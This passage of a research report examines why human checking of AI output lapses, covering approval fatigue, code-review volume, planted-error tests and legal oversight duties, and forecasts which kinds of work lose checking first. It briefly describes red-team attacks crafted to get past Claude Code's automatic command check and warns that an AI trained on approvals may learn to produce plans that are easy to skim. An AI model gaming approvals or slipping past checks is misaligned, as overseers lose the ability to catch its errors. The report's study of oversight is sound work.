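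### How much checking makes sense

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible person would spend checking a draft that may contain one serious error. If there is an error, she needs κ minutes on average to find it and R minutes to repair it. An error that she misses costs L minutes of work later. If a share q of drafts contain an error, the best time to spend on each check is

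V = κ × ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = κ ÷ (L − R)

Each extra minute of checking is less likely than the last to reveal an error, and after V minutes the expected benefit of another minute no longer justifies the time. If q is below q₀, she shouldn't check at all.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and L is 600, which makes q₀ about 0.85%. The model leaves out boredom, but we can add it by counting an unpleasant minute as two minutes. The table starts from Lijo's example and changes one thing at a time.

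| Situation | Drafts with an error | Time spent checking | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lijo's costs | 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% |
| The AI is more reliable | 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% |
| More reliable, and repairing the draft is unpleasant | 2% | 4.2 minutes | 57% |
| More reliable, and checking is unpleasant | 2% | 0.8 minutes | 15% |
| More reliable, and the checker bears a tenth of the later cost | 2% | None | 0% |

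When the AI improves, the catch rate falls from 92% to 58%, yet the same share of drafts (0.85%) goes out with an error.

In the cost model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, disliking the task hardly affects whether people check, but disliking the check affects it a great deal. This favours the idea that checking is itself a chore over the drudgery hypothesis. However, the model's costs are invented, and real people don't calculate them when deciding whether to check.

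Lijo did test one prediction, but on AI reviewers instead of people. When reviewers were told that the AI writing the drafts made errors a tenth as often as it really did, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they knew the true rate. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate.

### Trust that nobody tests

*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) summarises a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Workers reported less critical thinking when they were confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were confident that they could do it themselves or evaluate the result. Their general trust in generative AI made no significant difference.

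If people feel more competent at work they identify with, that confidence might help them keep checking. But these findings rest on workers' own accounts of their thinking, and confidence was a poor guide to effective checking in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked Americans in May 2025 whether they checked AI output, and why. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. Those who didn't check said the task was unimportant, they trusted the AI, or checking would waste the time they were trying to save. One blamed laziness. The researchers don't describe anyone giving dislike of the original task as a reason, although people may not recognise it as one.

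Some respondents checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) suggests why such trust can be hard to correct. In its simulation, users learn how good the AI really is only when they verify an answer. Otherwise they get a vaguer and more favorable impression.

Collecting good evidence that an AI needs no checking takes a lot of work. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Most people will probably start checking less before they reach that number.

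Bad experiences with AI seem to make people check more. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had problems with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified AI output, compared with 80.8% of the others. They may also have discovered the problems by checking.

Repetitive chores give people many chances to see a machine work correctly, so trust often grows along with drudgery. But a programmer who loves the work also sees the machine run hundreds of harmless commands, and may come to trust it for the same reason.

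### Hidden errors and long queues

Among the people who answered Kelley and colleagues' question about checking, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Someone who checks only then will catch a restaurant bill of £4,000 but not one that is £4 too high. Errors in chores may be harder to catch this way, because often nobody wants to read the result, as with the sales manager's expense claim.

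Volume makes each check shorter. Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which someone reviews before they become part of the program. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on particular lines fell by 22%. They didn't become more lenient towards code written by people.

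The follow-up study *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience even after adjusting for the date, while the date itself made almost no difference. This suggests that the rise wasn't simply due to better agents. Another possible explanation is that reviewers learned to give the agents better instructions, since the person who reviews an agent's work is often the one who asked for it.

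Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the figure for code written by people. Both findings can be true if people review more of the agents' work but check each piece less closely. Neither study planted errors, so we don't know how the share of errors that reviewers caught changed.

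Many chores come in bulk, so tedious work is often high-volume work too. Volume can also make work tedious. Someone who would enjoy reviewing four changes a day may find it dull when an agent writes forty.

### Losing the skill to check

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI gradually wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They cite research linking heavy use of automation to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and a reduced ability to spot anything abnormal. In one early study they cite, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. They also describe experienced developers who assumed code was correct because it passed its tests.

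Most of this research doesn't measure whether the same people catch fewer planted errors after months of using AI. Measuring brain connectivity while people write an essay is very different from testing whether they miss a wrong dose in a patient's notes. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the more skilled programmers caught more silent defects, but that doesn't show that AI erodes skill. One interviewee did say that AI had left their coding skills "rusty".

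If skills fade with disuse, drudgery could harm checking even if boredom has no direct effect. People hand over more of their chores, so they practise them less, and they have little reason to want them back. A bookkeeper who hasn't reconciled an account by hand for five years may not recognise a strange entry, while an amateur baker still bakes every weekend because she enjoys it. In the formula, a high D now would lower c later. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, which would mean taking back some of the tasks they were happiest to hand over.

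### When a maker becomes a reviewer

If checking is itself a chore, delegating work that people enjoy should make their jobs duller, and some evidence from programmers supports this.

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 people, most of them software engineers, to rate 26 aspects of programming with and without AI. With AI, they reported less deep focus, less control over the code and its design, less conversation with colleagues about technical problems, and more switching between tasks. The differences were larger for people with at least five years' experience. The sample is small and the answers depend on memory, but earlier research described in the paper is consistent with these results. In that research, engineers surveyed twice, six months apart, reported that their effort was shifting from creating code to verifying it.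 The share who thought AI had made their mental load, flow or feedback worse rose from 14% to 27%.

Developers complain about this online too. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to help analyse 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, from which they built a theory of code review. In their theory, people with more code to review spend more of their time reviewing, which lowers their motivation and makes their reviews shallower. One developer felt more drained by a few hours of reading AI code than by twice as long writing code. But the theory is based on what developers believe, and people who like reviewing may have less reason to post about it.

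Reviewing can also be harder than writing. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing one, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's reasoning. The practitioners in *Coding With AI* (2025) missed the satisfaction of solving problems themselves, and reviewers may miss it too, because they are working through a solution someone else devised.

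Checking isn't always boring. Mali and colleagues cite a study in which developers found it more satisfying to find and fix bugs than to do their work in general. Another showed that code review at Microsoft spread knowledge through the team and led people to better solutions. Reviewing an agent's code may offer fewer of these rewards, since there is no colleague to teach. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), half of the developers surveyed agreed that review was no longer a useful way to learn low-level programming techniques, while 28% disagreed. But some interviewees let AI find the small defects so they could concentrate on the design, which may be more interesting to review.

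These studies are reasonably good evidence that delegation can make work duller, at least for programmers. But none of them shows that the people who find reviewing dullest also miss the most errors.

### What a legal duty can achieve

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output, and override it. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, after an amendment that The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

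A bored person can have all these abilities and not use them. The law can ensure that a company gives somebody the authority and enough information to stop the system, which is useful in an emergency, but it can't make that person read the four-hundredth case of the week. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance rules include little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require.

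Professional liability makes the checker bear part of the cost of a mistake. In the calculation based on Lijo's example, someone who bore a tenth of that cost had no reason to check, while someone who bore all of it caught 58% of errors. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they checked because they were responsible for the result or didn't want to send a client something wrong. But liability depends on the error being discovered. If only one missed error in 20 is traced to the person who signed, a £10,000 penalty has an expected cost of £500 per missed error.

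Product defaults affect people whether or not they fear a penalty. A default that asks for approval of every command can formally satisfy a duty but protect very little, as Claude Code's 97% approval rate and 13.6% catch rate illustrate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest requesting explicit verification only before consequential steps, or having people record their own view before they see the AI's. They also recommend breaks and rotating people between tasks, which address boredom more directly.

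Companies may hesitate to add such friction. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which forcing people to think made them accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The participants did best with the versions they liked least. Approval clicks can also mislead developers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train an AI using approvals as a sign of success, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim.

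A regulator could instead ask for evidence that oversight works. A hospital or bank would plant a few known errors, keep them from harming anyone, and report how many its staff caught. If a checker missed several, the employer could give them a break, a different task or more training. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use this kind of monitoring to judge staff performance, and that people may learn to aim for the measure instead of the careful work it is meant to track.

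### The experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could also use planted errors to test whether drudgery itself lowers checking. They would need to vary how people feel about a task without changing the task. They could recruit equal numbers of people who love planning trips but hate budgeting and people who feel the opposite, then randomly assign each person to check an AI's trip plans or its budgets. The same plans and budgets would then be checked both by people who love that kind of work and by people who hate it.

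Everyone would receive the same bonus for catching an error and the same information about how often the AI is wrong. The trip plans and budgets would take equally long to check. Each person would get a sheet with all the facts needed to check them, since people tend to know more about what they love. After a run of correct outputs, the researchers would plant one serious error and record who caught it.

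Further groups could test the rival explanations. The table shows how each change should affect the catch rate if only one explanation were true.

| Change | Drudgery | Stakes and trust | Checking is itself a chore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hated task instead of a loved one | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| A smaller bonus, or a longer run of correct outputs before the error | Stays the same | Falls | Stays the same |
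| A duller way of making the same check in the same time | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |

If people catch 50% of errors in loved tasks and 20% in hated ones, a study with about 39 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance level. If the rates were 50% and 40%, it would need about 388 per group. The larger number is safer to plan for because identity changed people's choices by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4 in the product experiments by Leung and colleagues, and 50% is 1.25 times 40%.

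Planting more errors per person would give more data from fewer people, but it would also teach them that the AI is unreliable. With 30% of answers wrong, as in the study by Irons and colleagues, people have good reason to stay alert. One error in every 50 outputs would be more realistic, but each session would take much longer.

No published experiment seems to have done all this, although researchers have tried most of the parts separately. Leung and colleagues varied identity but didn't measure checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the stakes and the effort of checking, but had everyone solve mazes. Dissanayake and colleagues planted silent defects without varying how people felt about the work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) put errors into AI plans for office writing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026)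 lists earlier experiments, including some with wrong advice on law school admission questions and management consulting tasks.

An employer that already plants errors to test its checkers could get a rough answer sooner. It could ask them which kinds of work they would be glad to give up, then compare how often two people catch the planted errors when they check the same kind of document but feel differently about it.

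## Which kinds of work will lose human checking first

An employer can test how well its staff check work by planting errors. Anyone who has to write a policy or choose software before running such a test needs a forecast. The forecast below covers ten kinds of work. Its scores, rankings and probabilities are the author's inferences from the evidence on each, and other people could reasonably score several of the ten differently.

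### When checking counts as lost

A kind of work has lost human checking if most AI outputs take effect without a person examining them, or if people catch fewer than a fifth of the serious errors planted in those outputs. The second test covers outputs that people approve without really reading.

AI must also do at least a tenth of the work, so that a few enthusiasts can't decide the result. Checks by machines don't count as human checks, even if they are better. The forecast covers the United States, except for code, where the data come from public projects anywhere. If nobody publishes suitable figures for a kind of work by the deadline, the forecast for it stays unresolved.

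Human checking of coding agents' commands has already broken down, since Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the planted dangerous ones. Google Cloud describes the same habit outside paid testing, in a team that began to click "Approve" reflexively when an agent kept asking about small changes.

### Scoring ten kinds of work

Each score in the table runs from 1 to 5, and a higher score means checking is more likely to lapse. Drudgery is scored for the task AI takes over, such as writing code, and effort is scored for the human check, such as reviewing that code. The last factor counts twice in the total because a law or a large possible loss can keep people checking regardless of the other scores. Scores marked "data" are based on figures, and the rest are judgements.

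| Kind of work | Drudgery | AI does it now | Effort of checking | Errors stay hidden | Low stakes, weak legal duty | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commands in coding | 3 | 5 (data) | 4 (data) | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Code review | 2 (data) | 4 (data) | 5 (data) | 4 (data) | 3 | 21 |
| Invoices and expenses | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Routine email | 4 (data) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
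| Scheduling and travel booking | 5 (data) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Loan files | 4 (data) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| Clinical notes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Legal citations | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 (data) | 16 |
| Fiction and personal writing | 1 (data) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Supervised driving | 3 | 2 (data) | 5 (data) | 1 | 1 (data) | 13 |

Only 14 of the 50 scores are based on data, and even those involve judgement, because someone has to decide whether a given level of delegation deserves a 4 or a 5.

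Some of the drudgery scores draw on a survey by Shao and colleagues, who asked workers to rate from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to take over individual tasks. Scheduling client appointments averaged 5.00 among tax preparers, the highest of any task, and correcting past pay errors averaged 4.60 among payroll clerks. Writing stories and articles averaged 1.60 among editors. But few people rated each task, and differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the variation in ratings, so a score for a kind of work can be badly wrong for a particular person.

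A kind of work can also include very different tasks. Accountants rated preparing and examining financial records only 1.75, although invoices score 5 for drudgery here. Travel clerks rated tracing lost baggage 1.50, so even people in the travel business don't want to hand over everything.

### How much AI already does

The best adoption figures are for code. Agents opened more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

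Records differ on how often people review this code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted formal reviews in open-source AI projects up to June 2026. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use. For changes with signs of AI use, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so it seems to come from people who submit a lot of code. Among 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes in a quarter, the share fell below 30%.

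Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% of 230 agent-written changes were merged without a human reviewer in May and June 2026. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found even less human review. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects, 5,350 (16%) had a recorded review that involved a person. The true share is probably higher, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. (The paper also says 40% of the reviewed requests involved both people and agents, but its own counts give 31%.) Agarwal and colleagues reported the most reassuring figure, with 14% lacking human review in early 2026.

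There seems to be no comparable public count for scheduling or travel, so their scores for current use are guesses. There is better evidence of what people want, though someone who wants an agent to book flights may not have one that can. When Wheeler and colleagues asked how AI should schedule appointments, 76.8% of the usable answers described it carrying out the task itself. People wanted AI to do the entire task in 21.1% of answers about travel and 25.3% of those about communication.

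Customer service could be an eleventh row, but the evidence is no better. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. That prediction would still come true if companies kept small teams for difficult complaints while software answered most customers and no employee read its replies. Customers would read the replies, but they might not know if the refund policy in them was wrong.

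A survey of 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025 gives a rough baseline for businesses in general (Gartner, 2025). Three quarters of the managers were at least piloting some form of AI agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight.

### Two rankings

The full scores give a different order than drudgery alone would. If drudgery were the only factor, scheduling and invoices would lose human checking first, and code would be near the end.

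| Kind of work | Rank by drudgery alone | Rank by all factors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commands in coding | 7= | 1 |
| Code review | 9 | 2 |
| Invoices and expenses | 1= | 3 |
| Routine email | 3= | 4 |
| Scheduling and travel booking | 1= | 5 |
| Loan files | 3= | 6 |
| Clinical notes | 3= | 7= |
| Legal citations | 3= | 7= |
| Fiction and personal writing | 10 | 9 |
| Supervised driving | 7= | 10 |

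Predictions based on drudgery and on volume differ most for code. Most developers identify with coding, so if people first stop checking work that feels like a chore, developers should keep reading what agents write. But agents produce more than people can comfortably read. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though a company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. Individual commands are likely to lose human checking even sooner than code because they arrive by the dozen and nearly all of them are harmless.

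Scheduling drops from joint first to fifth because checking it takes seconds. Someone whose agent has booked a dentist's appointment will look at the date before she goes, even if she dislikes making appointments. Agents also probably haven't done enough scheduling yet for most people to have lost the habit of checking.

Clinical notes and legal citations are about as dull as email, but they rank lower because a doctor or lawyer signs them and can lose a career over a serious mistake. Loan files rank lower for a similar reason, but they drop less because a wrongly rejected applicant may never learn of the error. The scores for stakes may overstate how much this protects human checking, since the Delaware lawyer had strong professional reasons to verify his citations and didn't.

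Driving comes last because an error is visible within seconds and can kill the driver who should have caught it. Drivers do get distracted, but even the most distracted group in the Volvo study was doing something else only about a third of the time.

Across all ten rows, the two rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.16. Without the two coding rows, the correlation rises to 0.84, partly because drudgery is one of the scores in the total. Removing drudgery from the total lowers it to 0.46. So drudgery may be a fair guide to which office and household work will lose human checking first, but a poor one for programming, where people delegate much work they care about.

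The order depends somewhat on the weights. If stakes and legal duty counted only once, the first three places would stay the same, but loan files would rise to fourth and scheduling would fall to eighth.

### Code and scheduling in the formula

Agents start about 40% of pull requests, so D in the formula U = D × (1 − c) is about 0.4 for code. Amplifying estimates that a person reviews 56% of AI-written changes, while Bodkin and colleagues put the share at about 72%. Reviewers might catch between 28% and 51% of defects, as programmers did in the two rounds of an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

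At worst, c is 0.56 × 0.28, or about 0.16, and U is 0.4 × 0.84, or about 0.34. At best, c is 0.72 × 0.51, or about 0.37, and U is about 0.25. The lower value of c is below a fifth, so code review may already have fallen below that threshold without anyone measuring it. However, the calculation combines data from different projects and a laboratory experiment, and experienced reviewers may do better than the experiment's participants.

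For scheduling, both numbers are guesses. If AI does between 5% and 20% of it and people effectively check between 50% and 90% of the results, U is between 0.005 (0.05 × 0.1) and 0.10 (0.2 × 0.5). Even the top of that range is well below the bottom of the range for code.

That could change quickly if people hand over as much as they want to. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people wanted to hand over about 60% of travel and communication. At that level, with the same range for c, U would be between 0.06 and 0.30. Scheduling could therefore catch up with code even if people checked each booking as well as before.

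### Where a machine takes over the check

In coding, a machine is often ready to replace the human reviewer. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company made this change deliberately. Before the change, human reviewers approved more than half of PRs without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. The company concluded that people should agree on what to build, while AI could verify most routine changes. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive more than 93% of changes at the software company, and over 19% are merged with no human reviewer.

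Many of the changes approved without comment may have been fine. Bodkin and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that AI review can adequately replace human understanding, at least where AI is helping to build more powerful AI. An AI reviewer may also share the weaknesses of the AI that wrote the code. In the survey that Kerner reports, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written, and only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

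Outside testing can measure how well a machine check works. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the automatic check in Claude Code with commands designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. No test of this kind seems to have compared human and AI reviewers on the same planted defects in finished code.

Software also checks bookkeeping and could partly check legal citations. It can look up whether a decision exists and contains the quoted text, but judging whether the decision supports the lawyer's argument is harder.

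Email, clinical notes and rejected loan applications usually lack the kind of backup checks that code has. A calendar can warn of two meetings at the same time, but it can't detect that the user meant a different Dr Patel. Losing human checking may therefore do more harm here than in code, even if it happens later and affects fewer outputs.

### Probabilities for 2027 and 2029

The table gives the probability that each kind of work will have lost human checking by the end of each year.

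| Kind of work | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | Main reason | Public record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commands in coding | Already crossed | Already crossed | People miss most dangerous commands, and a machine now checks by default | Anthropic's test with planted commands |
| Code review | 45% | 70% | Agents write more than people can read | A repeat of the review counts by Bodkin and colleagues, for AI-written changes |
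| Invoices and expenses | 40% | 70% | Software can submit, match and approve small claims | Software companies' counts of claims that no employee opened |
| Routine email | 25% | 45% | Messages are low-stakes, but most people still press send themselves | Email providers' counts of AI-written messages that nobody opened before they went out |
| Scheduling and travel booking | 20% | 45% | People want agents to do it, but a look at the date takes seconds | Booking companies' counts of agents' bookings that no user reviewed |
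| Loan files | 15% | 30% | Wrong rejections stay hidden, but lenders answer to regulators | A regulator's review of how many AI decisions staff read |
| Clinical notes | 15% | 30% | Doctors sign every note, but may stop reading closely | A hospital study with errors planted in drafts |
| Legal citations | 10% | 25% | Courts punish false citations, but software may take over the check | A test with false citations planted at several law firms |
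| Fiction and personal writing | 5% | 10% | People usually want to read what they sign | A study with errors planted in people's AI-assisted drafts |
| Supervised driving | 3% | 5% | Drivers still watch the road most of the time | Camera studies like those of IIHS and MIT |

Added together, the probabilities imply that one or two of the nine undecided kinds of work will lose human checking by the end of 2027, and about three by the end of 2029.

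The 45% for code review is a compromise between conflicting evidence. People still formally review about 72% of AI-written changes in the projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, and that share would have to fall below half. But the agents' share of pull requests more than doubled in six months. *Habituation at the Gate* also found that as reviewers gained experience, they took 3.5 times as long to respond to agents' pull requests and commented less on individual lines. The paper attributes this to the requests waiting in longer queues and receiving less attention.

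Clinical notes and legal citations are more likely to meet the second test than the first. In 2029, doctors will probably still open and sign each note, but they may catch fewer than one in five planted errors. Charlotin's database of false citations can't settle the question for lawyers, because it doesn't count the ones lawyers caught before filing.

The figure for fiction leaves out novels that sellers generate in bulk. Those sellers see a story only as a product and may publish thousands without reading one. If the row included these novels, 10% by the end of 2029 would be far too low.

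Several of these records don't exist yet. Email and booking companies may not want to publish how many messages and reservations nobody looks at, so those two rows are the most likely to stay unresolved.

### How other forecasts compare

Published forecasts focus more on how widely organisations will use agents than on whether people will catch the agents' mistakes. Gartner (2026) expects disruption in business software to first affect work that needs many approvals and depends on timing, with authority moving to agents that act within set policies. This fits the high ranking of invoices and expenses, but Gartner attributes the change to the delay that approvals cause and does not mention tedium.

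In a second forecast, Gartner expects at least 80% of governments to use AI agents for routine decisions by 2028, and 70% of government agencies to require explainable AI and a human in the loop by 2029 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Governments to deploy AI agents, tighten oversight by 2029*). Both predictions could come true even if checking fails, because an official could click through 300 benefit decisions a day and still satisfy the requirement on paper, much like the ICO's recruiting manager. Gartner (2026) warns that approvals can degrade under time pressure or fatigue and create "a false sense of safety".

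The headline of Digital Terminal's *Gartner Predicts 40% of Enterprises Will Decommission Autonomous AI Agents by 2027* suggests the opposite trend. If companies withdraw agents, D falls and people do more of the work themselves again. But a company that withdraws one unreliable agent may keep ten others that it has stopped checking, so human checking could decline further even if the forecast is right.

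### What would prove the ranking wrong

The ranking by all factors would fail if, by the end of 2029, scheduling, email and clinical notes have all lost human checking while people still review at least 70% of AI-written code changes and catch a good share of planted defects. Drudgery would then have been the better predictor, and this report would have been wrong to give volume and effort the weight it did.

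Evidence against the forecast could arrive much sooner. If the decline in unreviewed changes that Agarwal and colleagues found continues through 2027, teams are coping with the volume better than forecast. Agarwal and colleagues suggest how teams might do this, such as by requiring a person's approval only for important changes or refusing to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse.

The high weight on stakes and legal duty would look wrong if medical or legal work lost human checking before office email did. If two groups checked the same documents and the group that disliked the work missed far more errors, drudgery should get a much larger weight in every row.

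### What to measure now

A finance manager whose company has just started using an agent to process invoices should first find out what share of them anyone opens before the payment goes out, and whether that share differs between a £40 taxi fare and a £20,000 supplier bill. The software's approval log records only approval clicks, so it doesn't show whether anyone opened the invoice.

She can then plant about 30 serious errors over a few months, make sure no money leaves the company because of them, and count how many her staff catch. If they catch 11 or more, the true catch rate is very unlikely to be a fifth or lower, since a rate of a fifth would produce that result less than 3% of the time. If they catch two or fewer, the rate is probably below a fifth. If they catch three to ten, she needs to plant more errors. She should also run the same errors through any automatic check to see whether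 it catches the ones people miss.

For complex work such as code, she could also borrow the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. An independent auditor picks a finished piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they fail to understand one piece in ten, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of catching at least one. Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading AI company, so their cost and reliability are uncertain.

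Easily available measures can mislead her. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half between early 2024 and mid-2026, even on changes with no sign of AI use. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but better code would also attract fewer comments. Her first test with planted errors is most useful before her staff get used to the agent, because she can then repeat it after six months or a major software update and see whether the catch rate has fallen.
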